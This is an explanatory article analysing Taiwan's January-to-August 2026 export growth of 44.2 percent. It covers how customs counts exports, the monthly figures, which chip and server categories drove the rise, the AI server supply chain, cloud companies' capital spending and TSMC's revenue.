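# Taiwan's 2026 export surge and the demand for AI hardware

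## What do the 44.2 percent and the $574.3 billion measure?

From January to August 2026, Taiwan exported goods worth $574.34 billion, 44.2 percent more than in the same eight months of 2025. Imports rose almost as fast, by 40.4 percent to $437.43 billion, leaving a trade surplus of $136.91 billion. Taiwan's Ministry of Finance published these totals on 9 September 2026. Exports have grown without a break since late 2023, but the 2026 pace is rare for an economy of Taiwan's size. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced computer chips and many of the servers that hold them.

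The ministry credits the rise mainly to demand for artificial intelligence (AI) hardware, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the servers and network equipment around them. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026), Beatrice Tsai, who heads the ministry's Department of Statistics, named four causes when she presented the August figures: AI-driven demand for advanced chips, steady world growth that AI investment was helping to support, restocking before big smartphone launches, and shortages in the electronics industry that kept pushing prices up. Customs officers record what a product is, where it is going and what it is worth, but not whether a given chip will end up in a data center or a phone, so the ministry's explanation of the 44.2 percent rise is a judgement rather than a measurement.

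### How customs counts an export

The figures are based on the declarations that exporters file with the Customs Administration, an agency of the finance ministry. A shipment is counted in the month in which customs releases the goods, under the rules in the Customs Administration's *Total Imports/Total Exports*. The figures exclude services, which do not pass through customs.

Customs values exports "free on board", meaning what the goods are worth at the Taiwanese port or airport, before freight and insurance for the journey abroad. It values imports with freight and insurance to Taiwan included. Both values exclude duties and sales tax, according to the Customs Administration's *貿易統計資料問題*, a page of questions and answers on the trade statistics. Because only the import figures include transport costs, the published trade surplus is somewhat smaller than it would be if exports and imports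 were valued the same way.

Since 2016 Taiwan has used the general trade system, which counts nearly all goods that cross the border. The older "special" system left out goods that were only stored in bonded warehouses, logistics centers or free-trade zones before they moved on. The official description of the data, *Trade value of imports and exports* (2014), also lists re-exports, which are foreign goods that enter Taiwan and leave again, as part of the total. The Ministry of Agriculture's *105年貿易統計改制對農產品進出口之影響評估* (2016) found that the broader coverage raised the 2015 figures for farm exports by 0.2 percent and for farm imports by 3.0 percent. The effect on electronics may well differ, since storage and redistribution play a different role in that trade.

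More importantly, customs records the whole value of a product, including the parts that Taiwan bought from elsewhere. Suppose a firm imports $80 of components, builds them into a server and ships it for $100. Exports rise by $100, imports by $80 and the surplus by $20 (ignoring freight). The 2026 totals follow a similar pattern. Exports in the eight months were about $176 billion higher than a year earlier, but imports were about $126 billion higher, so the surplus widened by only about $50 billion. That $50 billion is not a measure of Taiwan's earnings from the boom, because imports also include fuel, factory machinery and consumer goods. But treating the full $176 billion as new Taiwanese income would be a larger mistake.

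The totals are also in US dollars and are not adjusted for inflation. If the price of a memory chip doubles and Taiwan ships the same number of chips, the value of its memory chip exports doubles. In September, the ministry named higher prices for electronic products as one of the drivers of exports. Customs converts Taiwan dollars at an average of the buying and selling rates that it publishes three times a month, so growth in US dollars differs from growth in Taiwan dollars when the exchange rate changes.

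### Exports and export orders

News reports often give the customs figure alongside a larger one for export orders, which Focus Taiwan describes as orders "placed by foreign companies with Taiwanese businesses". A different ministry, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, publishes the export orders figure. Export orders reached $97.94 billion in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's July export orders up amid continued AI demand* (2026), while customs exports that month were $75.30 billion.

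Export orders and customs exports differ in timing and in how they treat goods made abroad. A firm may win an order in July and ship it in the autumn. Many Taiwanese companies also run factories abroad, and an order counts in full even if the firm fills it from a plant in Mexico or China. Customs exports would include only the parts that the firm sends from Taiwan to that plant, because the finished machine never leaves a Taiwanese port.

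Orders in the first seven months of 2026 came to $602.03 billion, up 52.5 percent, while exports came to $491.95 billion, up 44.7 percent. A headline that reports orders as Taiwanese "exports" will therefore overstate what left the island by more than a fifth. Orders are useful mostly as a sign of future exports.

### The months of 2026

Monthly exports varied a fair amount over the eight months. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026) gives the figures for January and February, *AI boosts Taiwan's July exports; electronics component sales hit high* (2026) gives those for March, May and July, and *Taiwan's June exports hit third-highest monthly level on record* (2026) gives June's. The April figure is the seven-month total minus the other six months. The last two rows of the table extend the series past August.

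| Month of 2026 | Exports (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 65.77 | 69.9 |
| February | 49.80 | 20.6 |
| March | 80.18 | about 51 (March to May together) |
| April | 67.6 | about 51 (March to May together) |
| May | 78.48 | about 51 (March to May together) |
| June | 74.83 | 40.3 |
| July | 75.30 | 32.9 |
| August | 82.40 | 41.0 |
| **January to August** | **574.34** | **44.2** |
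| September | 87.22 | 60.9 |
| October | 96.76 | 58.9 |

The growth rate for March to May is calculated from other figures. Growth of 44.7 percent in January to July 2026 implies that exports in the same months of 2025 were about $340 billion. Subtracting January and February ($80 billion), June ($53.3 billion) and July ($56.7 billion) leaves about $150 billion for March to May 2025, compared with $226 billion for the same months of 2026.

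Exports fell 24.3 percent from January to February 2026 because February had fewer working days, with the Lunar New Year and the Peace Memorial Day holiday on 28 February. The New Year moves between January and February. In 2025 it fell at the end of January, which reduced that month's exports and accounts for some of the 69.9 percent growth in January 2026. That rate, the highest since January 2010, appears in the news stream attached to Liu's *Taiwan Exports Hit Record High in November* (2025) on the data site Trading Economics. It is more sensible to take the two months together. Their combined exports grew by 44.5 percent from a year earlier, almost exactly the rate for the whole eight months.

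The year-earlier base also affects the growth rates in later months. Between August and September 2026, growth jumped from 41.0 to 60.9 percent, although exports themselves rose only 5.9 percent, because exports had dipped from about $58.4 billion in August 2025 to about $54.2 billion in September 2025. If they had held steady instead, growth in September 2026 would have been about 49 percent, so more than half of the apparent acceleration came from the dip a year earlier. October's growth of 58.9 percent is harder to attribute to a low base, because October 2025 was itself a very strong month.

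Dividing $574.34 billion by 1.442 gives exports of about $398 billion for January to August 2025, so the 44.2 percent increase amounts to about $176 billion. Exports averaged $49.8 billion a month in that 2025 period, and February 2026, the weakest month of the year so far, was about level with that average. Monthly exports first passed $60 billion in October 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025) and have exceeded that amount in every month of 2026 except February.

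Exports had already grown 34.9 percent in 2025, to $640.75 billion, so the 2026 growth was not a rebound from a weak year. Exports in the first eight months of 2026 equaled about 90 percent of the 2025 total, and the year's exports passed that total in September. By the end of that month they had reached $661.55 billion, up 46.2 percent, according to 黃's *台灣出口又噴了！9月衝上872億美元、年增逾6成 進出口、出超「三創高」* (2026), on the news site Newtalk. By the end of October they had reached $758.29 billion, up 47.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). The $574.3 billion figure was the latest available for only a month, from 9 September until the ministry released September's data on 8 October. The ministry will publish November's figures on 9 December.

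### Was August's surplus a record?

These monthly numbers are preliminary. Customs later replaces them with final values, and it revises the previous year's data every February and September. The changes are usually too small to matter for a growth rate of 44 percent, but they can change whether a month counts as a record, as seems to have happened in August 2026.

The ministry called August's surplus of $22.3 billion the largest ever, and the Taipei Times (2026) repeated the claim. *Taiwan Trade Surplus at 10-Month High* (Coloma, 2026), published on the day of the release, called it only the largest since October 2025. The ministry's first figures for October 2025, as LatestLY reported them, support Coloma's description. They put exports at $61.8 billion, imports at $39.22 billion and the surplus at $22.58 billion, which is larger than August's.

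The October 2026 figures imply revised totals for October 2025. Exports of $96.76 billion were up 58.9 percent, which puts the year-earlier figure at about $60.9 billion. Imports of $68.89 billion were up 75.1 percent, which gives about $39.3 billion. The surplus for October 2025 is then about $21.55 billion, roughly $1 billion lower than first reported, and nearly all of the change is in exports. August 2026 therefore set a record surplus in the revised data, but not when compared with the figure newspapers printed ten months earlier, so both descriptions were defensible. The surplus was higher still in September, at $23.63 billion, and in October, at $27.88 billion.

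Similar small mismatches appear elsewhere. Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Rise Less Than Expected* (2026) put exports for the first seven months at $493.0 billion, about 0.2 percent above the ministry's figure, but gave the same growth rate. Differences this small don't matter for most purposes.

### The longest run of growth

The present run began from a low point. Exports rose 3.4 percent in September 2023 after falling for twelve months in a row. The Taipei Times (2023) attributed the gain to demand for AI products, new smartphones and a low base for comparison. Tsai said then that exports were "coming out of the woods", but they fell again in October, by 4.5 percent to $38.11 billion. Customers were still working through stocks of unsold electronics, and exports over the first ten months of 2023 were down 12.9 percent. The Taipei Times reported that the category covering servers and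 related equipment still grew 37.6 percent in October, which Tsai attributed to AI applications in the United States.

Taiwan's exports have risen year on year in every month since November 2023, when they grew 3.8 percent (CME Group, 2023). August 2026 was the 34th consecutive month of growth, equalling the longest run on record, from November 1985 to August 1988. The run passed that record in September (Focus Taiwan, *September exports hit record monthly high, extend growth to 35 months*, 2026) and reached 36 months in October.

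Counting months of growth is a crude measure because it gives the same weight to the 3.8 percent rise in November 2023 and the 58.9 percent rise in October 2026. A depressed base also raised the growth rates in the first year or so. The change in the level of exports is more informative. Exports in October 2026 were about two and a half times those of October 2023.

### Taiwan among the world's exporters

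Taiwan was the world's twelfth-largest exporter of goods in 2025. TVBS's *台灣出口規模將超越日本！世界排名「坐8望7」刷新史上最好名次* reports that Tsai expects it to finish 2026 in seventh or eighth place, beating its previous best of ninth, in 1984 to 1987. She drew on World Trade Organization data for January to August, in which only China, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and South Korea exported more than Taiwan. The exact place is uncertain because those data omit the United Arab Emirates, which has ranked above Taiwan in the past.

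This ranking is by gross value, so Hong Kong ranks above Taiwan even though most of what it exports was made elsewhere. Taiwan's own total also includes a great deal of imported content.

The 1980s ranking had different causes. Tsai traced it to the rise of the personal computer industry and the Plaza Accord, the 1985 agreement among five large economies to weaken the dollar. The yen rose steeply afterwards, and foreign buyers moved orders from Japan to Taiwan.

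This time Taiwan is set to overtake Japan. Japan, which has more than five times Taiwan's population, exported $608.23 billion of goods in the first nine months of 2026, about $53 billion less than Taiwan. Taiwan exported more in every month except February. Tsai's first reason for Japan's weaker showing was that Japanese industry leans toward machinery and vehicles and has a fairly small share in semiconductors and related industries, so the AI boom has helped it much less. Her other reasons included competition from Chinese electric cars and the long movement of Japanese factories abroad as the population ages.

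## Which goods account for the rise?

Nearly all of the rise comes from two of the finance ministry's export categories. One is information, communication and audio-video products (ICT products), which includes servers, graphics cards, storage and network equipment. The other is electronic components, mostly chips. 黃 reports that the two together grew 59.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and made up 79 percent of exports.

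Those two percentages are enough to work out how much of the growth they supplied. Exports in the nine months came to $661.55 billion, about $209 billion more than a year earlier. The two categories' 79 percent share is about $523 billion. Dividing by 1.595 gives about $328 billion for the year before, so they added about $195 billion, or 93 percent of the whole increase. All other goods went from about $125 billion to $139 billion, a rise of about 11 percent. (The 79 percent is a rounded figure, so the true rate for other goods could be anywhere from 10 to 12 percent.)

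Which of the two categories did more depends on the months chosen and on how finely one sorts the goods.

### Broad categories and tariff codes

Every export declaration carries a code from the Harmonized System, a list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly all trading countries use. The first four digits of a code form its heading, the next two describe the good more specifically, and countries can add more digits of their own. Taiwan's finance ministry groups the thousands of codes into 11 main categories for its monthly release. Five headings cover most of the AI data center hardware that Taiwan exports.

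| Heading | AI-related goods | Other goods under the same heading | Ministry category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471, automatic data-processing machines | Servers | Laptops, desktop computers, hard disk drives | ICT products |
| 8473, parts and accessories | Graphics cards, server boards | Parts for ordinary computers | ICT products |
| 8517, communication equipment | Switches and routers | Smartphones | ICT products |
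| 8523, storage media | Solid-state drives | Memory cards, discs | ICT products |
| 8542, integrated circuits | AI processors, memory chips | Chips for phones, cars and appliances | Electronic components |

The borders are not perfectly sharp. Some circuit boards count as units of a computer, under 8471, and others as parts, under 8473.

Even the finer codes don't separate AI hardware from other goods. A server that trains AI models and a server that runs a bank's payroll both fall under 8471, and an AI processor shares its six-digit subheading with the main chip of a phone. Import categories can also obscure how goods are used. 卡優新聞網's *AI浪潮捲起千堆雪 8月出口824億美元新高* (2026) reports that August imports of consumer goods rose by $1.6 billion, of which solid-state storage devices supplied $1.21 billion. Some of those devices may well have gone into servers.

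A product's code also depends on how far it has been assembled when it leaves Taiwan. An AI processor exported as a finished chip counts under 8542, as an electronic component. The same processor counts under 8473 if a Taiwanese factory first mounts it on a board, and under 8471 if that board goes into a server. Either way, its value then appears in ICT products. Exports of ICT products can therefore grow faster than exports of components without demand moving away from chips, because more of the chips may be leaving on boards or in servers.

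### How much each category added in August

Exports of mineral products, mostly refined fuel, grew 70.2 percent in August 2026, faster than either technology category, but the category is small and added only $0.83 billion of the $23.97 billion total increase.

Exports of electronic components in August were $32.22 billion, up 58.0 percent from a year earlier. Dividing by 1.58 gives $20.39 billion for August 2025, so the category added $11.83 billion, or 49 percent of the total increase. Economists often divide a category's increase by total exports a year earlier instead. That total was $58.43 billion, so components contributed 20.2 percentage points. Contributions measured this way add up to the overall growth rate of 41.0 percent, with 20.2 points from components, 16.7 from ICT products and 4.1 from everything else.

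The table applies the first method to the main goods. The values and growth rates for August come from 卡優新聞網 and Focus Taiwan. The chip value is an estimate based on chips' 95 percent share of component exports in both July and October.

| Goods, August 2026 | Exports (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) | Added (billion US dollars) | Share of the increase (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
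| Electronic components | 32.22 | 58.0 | 11.83 | 49 |
| of which chips | about 31 | about 60 | 11.55 | 48 |
| ICT products | 33.10 | 41.8 | 9.76 | 41 |
| of which computers | about 24 | 40.4 | 6.87 | 29 |
| Mineral products | 2.00 | 70.2 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Base metals | 2.96 | 22.4 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Machinery | 2.68 | 15.2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| All other goods | 9.44 | about 8 | 0.66 | 3 |
| **Total** | **82.40** | **41.0** | **23.97** | **100** |

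ICT products were the larger category in August, but components contributed more to the rise. Monthly component exports passed $30 billion for the first time. ETtoday's *8月出口824億美元創新高* (2026) attributes the growth in component exports to orders for the most advanced chips and to memory chips, which sold in larger quantities and at higher prices.

### Did computers lead the rise?

Chips added $11.55 billion in August, well ahead of the $6.87 billion from what 卡優新聞網 calls "computers and their units". That item is almost certainly customs heading 8471, "automatic data-processing machines", which covers computers, including servers.

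Computers probably led the rise over January to August as a whole. ICT exports in those eight months came to $251.84 billion, according to ETtoday, already more than in any previous full year. Components came to roughly $200 billion, an estimate made by subtracting ICT products and September's components from the two categories' nine-month total. Together the two categories grew about 58 percent and added about $165 billion of the $176 billion increase.

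ICT products appear to account for $100 billion or more of the $165 billion rise, and components for a little over $60 billion. ICT exports from January to August 2026 were $251.84 billion, more than in any earlier full year, so the total for 2025 must have been lower. The growth rates for September and October 2026 imply ICT exports of $19.3 billion and $27.5 billion in the same months of 2025. If November and December 2025 each matched October, which is reasonable because total exports were slightly higher in those months, at most $150 billion is left for January to August 2025. On that basis, ICT exports grew by at least two-thirds in the first eight months of 2026. Component exports grew by about 45 percent.

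The ranking doesn't depend much on the guess about November and December. Even if ICT exports had fallen back to September's low level in both months, they would still have added more to the rise than components did.

In August, computers made up 72 percent of ICT exports and 70 percent of their growth. If those proportions held from January to August, computer exports over the eight months were worth about $180 billion, up by roughly two-thirds. That growth would have added at least $70 billion to exports, compared with about $60 billion for chips. Chips would have added more if computers supplied much less than three-fifths of the growth in ICT exports. The claim that computers led the rise is probably right for January to August and wrong for August alone.

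The largest contributor changed again right afterwards. The next table shows the dollar contributions for July to October, calculated from the growth rates that Focus Taiwan, 黃 and EconoTimes report.

| Month of 2026 | Added by components (billion US dollars) | Share of the increase (percent) | Added by ICT products (billion US dollars) | Share of the increase (percent) | Growth of all other goods (percent) |
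|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 9.3 | 50 | 7.2 | 38 | 16 |
| August | 11.8 | 49 | 9.8 | 41 | 16 |
| September | 9.7 | 29 | 19.9 | 60 | 26 |
| October | 12.4 | 35 | 20.1 | 56 | 26 |

September's ICT exports of $39.13 billion were 103 percent higher than a year earlier. Part of this increase comes from the dip in exports in September 2025, almost all of which was in ICT products. If ICT exports had held steady that month, the growth rate a year later would have been about 68 percent, still well above the 45.3 percent for components.

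Weak demand for servers doesn't seem to explain the slower growth of ICT exports in July and August. Customs exports in the category rose 29.5 percent in July, while export orders for information and communication products rose 89.5 percent, according to the broker KGI's *預估 8 月外銷訂單年增 63%，AI 需求維持強勁，接單可望延續高成長* (2026). Orders also cover goods made abroad, so the two rates can differ, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the hardware had been ordered and not yet shipped. ICT exports climbed from $31.37 billion in July to $47.60 billion in October.

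Weakness in laptops and in computer peripherals and components also slowed the category's growth in the summer. Focus Taiwan reported that Tsai attributed July's slower growth in sales to the United States largely to a fall in exports of peripherals and components. In September, according to ETtoday, Tsai said that rising component prices had led some laptop buyers to order early and others to wait, which could weaken the usual peak season. Laptops share heading 8471 with servers, so the 40.4 percent growth in computer exports in August probably understates the growth in server exports.

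### Four-fifths of exports in two categories

ICT products and components made up about 72 percent of Taiwan's exports in the first nine months of 2025 and 79 percent a year later. In October 2026 their combined share reached 83 percent, with ICT products at 49.2 percent and components at 33.8 percent, according to EconoTimes. (For August the Taipei Times gives 78.7 percent, but the category values work out at 79.3 percent, the share that Focus Taiwan reports.)

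The two categories' share of exports rises as long as they grow faster than everything else, even though most other goods are growing too. This concentration also means that changes in other industries have little effect on the total. At October's shares, a 20 percent fall in ICT exports would cut Taiwan's total exports by about 10 percent, while a doubling of machinery exports would add only 3 percent. The Taipei Times describes the concentration as a sign of both Taiwan's central place in the AI supply chain and the economy's growing dependence on demand for technology.

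The two categories' 93 percent of the increase is not the same as AI's share. It includes phone chips, laptops and other electronics that have little to do with data centers, and whose prices may also have risen. It also leaves out some goods in other categories that sell because of AI.

### The other goods

Exports outside the two technology categories have grown faster since July. The nine-month figures imply growth of roughly 7 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 percent in July and August and 26 percent in September and October. In August, nine of the ministry's 11 main categories grew.

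Fuel contributed more than any other category to the growth in non-technology exports in August. Mineral products supplied about a third of the $2.4 billion increase, nearly all of it from refined petroleum. ETtoday attributes the jump in petroleum exports to higher oil prices. Without mineral products, non-technology exports grew between 11 and 12 percent, compared with about 16 percent when they are included.

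Base metals also gained from higher world prices, but here AI demand played a part. Servers need a lot of circuit boards, which are made from copper-clad laminates, insulating sheets with thin copper foil bonded to them. Export orders for base metals rose 24.3 percent in July, which KGI attributes to AI-related demand for copper foil and laminates, a higher copper price, and demand for galvanized and coiled steel. Actual exports of base metals, as recorded by customs, grew at a similar rate in August, 22.4 percent.

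Growth in machinery exports rose from 10.8 percent in July to 35.5 percent in October, when these exports reached $2.88 billion. *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) attributes the acceleration to semiconductor firms buying chipmaking equipment as they expand their factories. Demand for machines that process glass for chip packaging also rose in August.

Gains were uneven within machinery, according to a second set of figures. *臺灣機械出口前十月突破兆元 AI、半導體需求強勁推升* (何, 2026) reports that machinery exports rose 21.8 percent in January to October, to $31.57 billion, with electronic and testing equipment among the main sources of growth. Over the same months, exports of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, slipped 0.2 percent to $1.66 billion. Exchange rates against the yen and the South Korean won had made Taiwanese machine tools harder to sell. These figures run higher than the ministry's ($3.59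 billion for October alone), probably because they cover more types of equipment.

Exports of electrical equipment grew 34.3 percent in July, to $1.69 billion according to Focus Taiwan, and 22.3 percent in August. Many countries are upgrading their power grids, partly to supply AI data centers. Some of the growth therefore comes from AI, as it does for chip-making machines, although both kinds of goods fall outside the two technology categories.

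A few industries did not share in the growth. Textile exports fell 9.1 percent in July and fell again in August, along with plastics and rubber. Exports of vehicles and other transport equipment fell 0.7 percent in July but grew in August. Export orders for optical products, which include display panels, fell 10.6 percent in July to $1.81 billion. Demand for panels was weak, and strong orders for optical inspection equipment, which KGI links to AI, offset only part of the decline.

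## How does spending on AI become an export from Taiwan?

Most of Taiwan's AI hardware exports begin with budgeted spending by cloud companies, the mostly American firms that build and rent out very large data centers. Several other firms then use that money to produce the servers. Customs officers record goods only when they cross Taiwan's border, so several of the most valuable steps in production don't appear in the trade figures until the finished server reaches a port or airport.

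The table follows one AI server rack, a cabinet of linked computers that a data center installs as a single machine.

| Step | Who does it, and where | What Taiwan's customs records |
|---|---|---|
| Capital budget | A cloud company, usually in the United States | Nothing |
| Design and order of the processor | Nvidia or another designer, mostly in the United States | Nothing |
| Making the processor | TSMC, in Taiwan | Imports of machines, blank wafers and chemicals |
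| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea | An import of memory chips |
| Advanced packaging and testing | TSMC and contractors such as ASE, in Taiwan | Nothing, if the processor stays in Taiwan |
| Boards, cooling and power supply | Specialist suppliers in Taiwan, China and Southeast Asia | Imports of the parts made abroad |
| Rack assembly and testing | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | An export of the whole rack, if the firm assembles it in Taiwan |

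### From the budget to the port

Only part of a cloud company's capital budget can reach Taiwan, because firms near the site supply the land, buildings and much of the electrical work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35 percent to data centers (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

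Processors are the most expensive part of an AI server. A cloud company can buy them from a designer such as Nvidia or develop its own, as Google does with its tensor processing units. Either way, the designer usually has no chip factory, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, which makes chips that its customers design (황, 2026, *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증*).

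TSMC builds the processors on silicon wafers, thin discs 30 centimeters across. Its machines lay down and etch one patterned layer after another until each wafer holds dozens of large processors or hundreds of small ones. The work takes months, so a processor that leaves Taiwan in August may have been ordered in the spring or earlier.

A processor also needs memory close by, because an AI model moves huge amounts of data between the two. High-bandwidth memory meets that need by stacking memory chips. Beatrice Tsai of the finance ministry said in June that South Korea had become a key source of imports because it supplies memory chips that data centers use heavily (Hsu, 2026, *AI drives exports to near record high*).

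In advanced packaging, TSMC or a contractor places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a common base, whose very fine wiring carries data between them far faster than an ordinary circuit board could. Packaging has become a substantial business in itself. heise's *Chip manufacturing* calculates that TSMC earned around 85 percent of its revenue in late 2025 from making chips, and most of the rest from advanced packaging.

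Other firms mount the packaged processors on circuit boards, together with general-purpose processors and network chips. The boards slide as trays into a rack, which can weigh more than a tonne when full. Dozens of AI processors in one rack give off more heat than fans can easily remove, so suppliers fit metal plates with liquid running through them. The assembler connects the trays, power supplies and coolant pipes, loads the software and tests the whole rack under load.

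Customs records goods when they cross the border, regardless of who owns them. Nvidia can own a processor that is still in Taiwan and sell it to a Taiwanese server maker without the processor leaving the island. The rack's export value then includes Nvidia's profit on the processor, although the processor was never counted as an import. This is another reason the trade surplus is a poor measure of what Taiwan earns.

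### How many racks make $1 billion?

HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 AI processors, would sell for about $3 million. At that price, $1 billion of exports equals about 333 racks, or about 24,000 processors.

Newer racks cost more. Analysts expect Hon Hai's revenue to grow 17 percent from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, partly because of a jump in the unit price of new racks, according to 三立新聞網's *單季稅後淨利775億元！鴻海Q3獲利超預期 投顧喊買新目標價曝* (2026), which doesn't give the price. At $4 million, 250 racks make $1 billion, and at $5 million, 200 do. Exports of ICT products in October 2026 were $20.1 billion higher than a year earlier, which is equivalent to 6,700 racks at the HSBC price or about 4,000 at $5 million. (The category includes plenty of other equipment, so these are not estimates of how many racks Taiwan shipped.)

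Where the firm assembles the rack also affects what customs records. If each of the 72 processors is worth $30,000, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, together they account for $2.16 million of the $3 million.

| What leaves Taiwan | Recorded under | Exports per rack | Exports for 333 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished rack | ICT products (computers) | $3 million | $1 billion |
| The processors alone, for assembly in Mexico | Electronic components (chips) | $2.16 million | About $720 million |

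The cloud company gets the same machine either way. But if a server maker moves assembly from Mexico to Taiwan, Taiwan's exports in this example rise by 39 percent even if the number of racks sold stays the same. In practice the difference would be smaller, because Taiwan also sends boards and cooling parts to factories abroad.

### Why the work is in Taiwan

Chipmaking is the hardest step to move. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. TSMC has since started production in Arizona, so the share is probably somewhat lower now. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost all AI companies work with it (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

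TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six elsewhere. Its executives said production abroad still costs more and will reduce its profit margins for years. Even with nearly 20 plants under construction, Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers keep asking for more.

The next step is packaging, and most of the plants that can join large processors to high-bandwidth memory are in Taiwan, close to the factories that make the processors. Designers could in principle fly finished wafers to another country, but other countries have less capacity for this work. Until that changes, even a processor made in Arizona may have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it.

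Server assembly is much easier to move. The big Taiwanese assemblers have factories on several continents, and in September 2026 firms in Taiwan expected to produce the goods for 49.3 percent of their export orders, by value, abroad. *外銷訂單連20紅！9月狂接1,142億美元創新高 AI雙引擎年增逾7成* (黃, 2026) reports that this share was 2.9 percentage points lower than a year earlier, mainly because makers of information and communication products were doing more of their production in Taiwan.

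Taiwan's cluster of suppliers is probably one reason AI racks are built there. Taiwanese firms make the copper-clad laminates for circuit boards, the glass cloth inside the laminates and the cooling systems. When a new rack overheats or fails a test, the engineers who designed the faulty part may be an hour's drive away. This matters more for AI racks than for ordinary servers, because designs change about every year and a single fault can hold up a machine worth millions of dollars. Saving a few weeks can be worth more to the buyer than cheaper labor elsewhere.

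### Is the cloud companies' spending large enough?

Spending by buyers of AI hardware rose at about the same time as Taiwan's exports and by a comparable amount, as we would expect if AI demand is the main cause of the export growth. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects from July to September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

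| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) | Plan for 2026 (billion US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | 114 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | about 30 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80 | 135 to 145 |
| **Four companies** | **over 210** | **84** | **720 to 740** |

Microsoft's figures for the quarter are the total minus the other three companies' figures. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes the four companies' planned spending for 2026 as nearly three times what they spent two years ago. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a larger total of up to $828 billion by including as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

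The four companies also raised their plans during the year. In January they expected to spend a little over $640 billion in 2026, and by October the low end of their guidance was about $80 billion higher. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering capacity, not because demand had weakened.

A comparison with Taiwan's exports has to exclude buildings and Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, since much of that other spending goes on things like warehouses. It was about $28 billion in the quarter, up from about $11 billion. Without it, the four companies' spending rose by about $79 billion from a year earlier. If 65 percent went on servers and networking, as at Alphabet, they spent about $51 billion more on that equipment than in the same quarter of 2025.

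Over the same three months, Taiwan's exports of ICT products and electronic components rose by about $68 billion. That is close enough to the increase in the companies' equipment spending to make the AI explanation plausible. If that spending had risen by only $10 billion, the explanation would have been much harder to support.

This test is rough because Alphabet's 65 percent may not apply to the other companies, some of the equipment came from factories outside Taiwan, and payments and shipments can fall in different quarters. Even if the four companies had bought everything from Taiwan, they would not account for the whole $68 billion. Some of the rest came from sales to other buyers of AI hardware, such as SpaceX and smaller cloud firms, and some came from products unrelated to AI.

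Orders from the United States, where the largest cloud companies are based, fit the same explanation. According to 黃, American customers placed export orders worth $45.38 billion in September, up 79.4 percent. Information and communication products accounted for $10.29 billion of the increase, or about half. Orders from Europe grew 68 percent, also with strong demand for these products.

### What TSMC's sales add

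Unlike customs codes, TSMC's accounts separate its customers' uses. Its revenue from January to August 2026 was NT$3,386.87 billion, up 39.3 percent, according to TSMC (2026). TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows that growth ranged from 17.5 percent in April to 67.9 percent in June, so one month's rate is a poor guide to the trend. Revenue from January to October was NT$4,485.6 billion, up 43.3 percent.

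These rates are in Taiwan dollars, while the export figures are in US dollars. In the third quarter, TSMC's revenue rose 50.9 percent in Taiwan dollars but 41.2 percent in US dollars, to $46.72 billion. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, attributes the gap to currency movements. TSMC's figures imply that a US dollar was worth about NT$29.9 in the third quarter of 2025 and NT$32.0 a year later.

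TSMC reports revenue by "platform", the kind of product a chip goes into. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, brought in 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21 percent (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). A year earlier, total revenue was $33.10 billion (TSMC, 2025), and high-performance computing made up 57 percent of it, as TSMC's finance chief Wendell Huang told investors on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*.

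| TSMC revenue, third quarter (billion US dollars) | 2025 | 2026 | Increase | Growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 18.9 | 31.8 | 12.9 | 68 |
| Everything else, including smartphones | 14.2 | 15.0 | 0.7 | 5 |
| **Total** | **33.1** | **46.7** | **13.6** | **41** |

High-performance computing therefore supplied about 95 percent of TSMC's growth. This is the best piece of evidence for the ministry's explanation because it shows what the extra chips were for. The platform also covers processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, so the figure doesn't measure AI demand alone. But PC demand was weak in 2026, so those chips are unlikely to explain growth of 68 percent.

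From January to August, TSMC's revenue was about NT$955 billion higher than a year earlier, or roughly $30 billion at NT$32 to the dollar, while Taiwan's exports rose by $176 billion. Most of the increase in exports must therefore come from what other firms add to TSMC's chips, including imported memory, designers' profits, boards and assembly, and from products that contain no TSMC chips.

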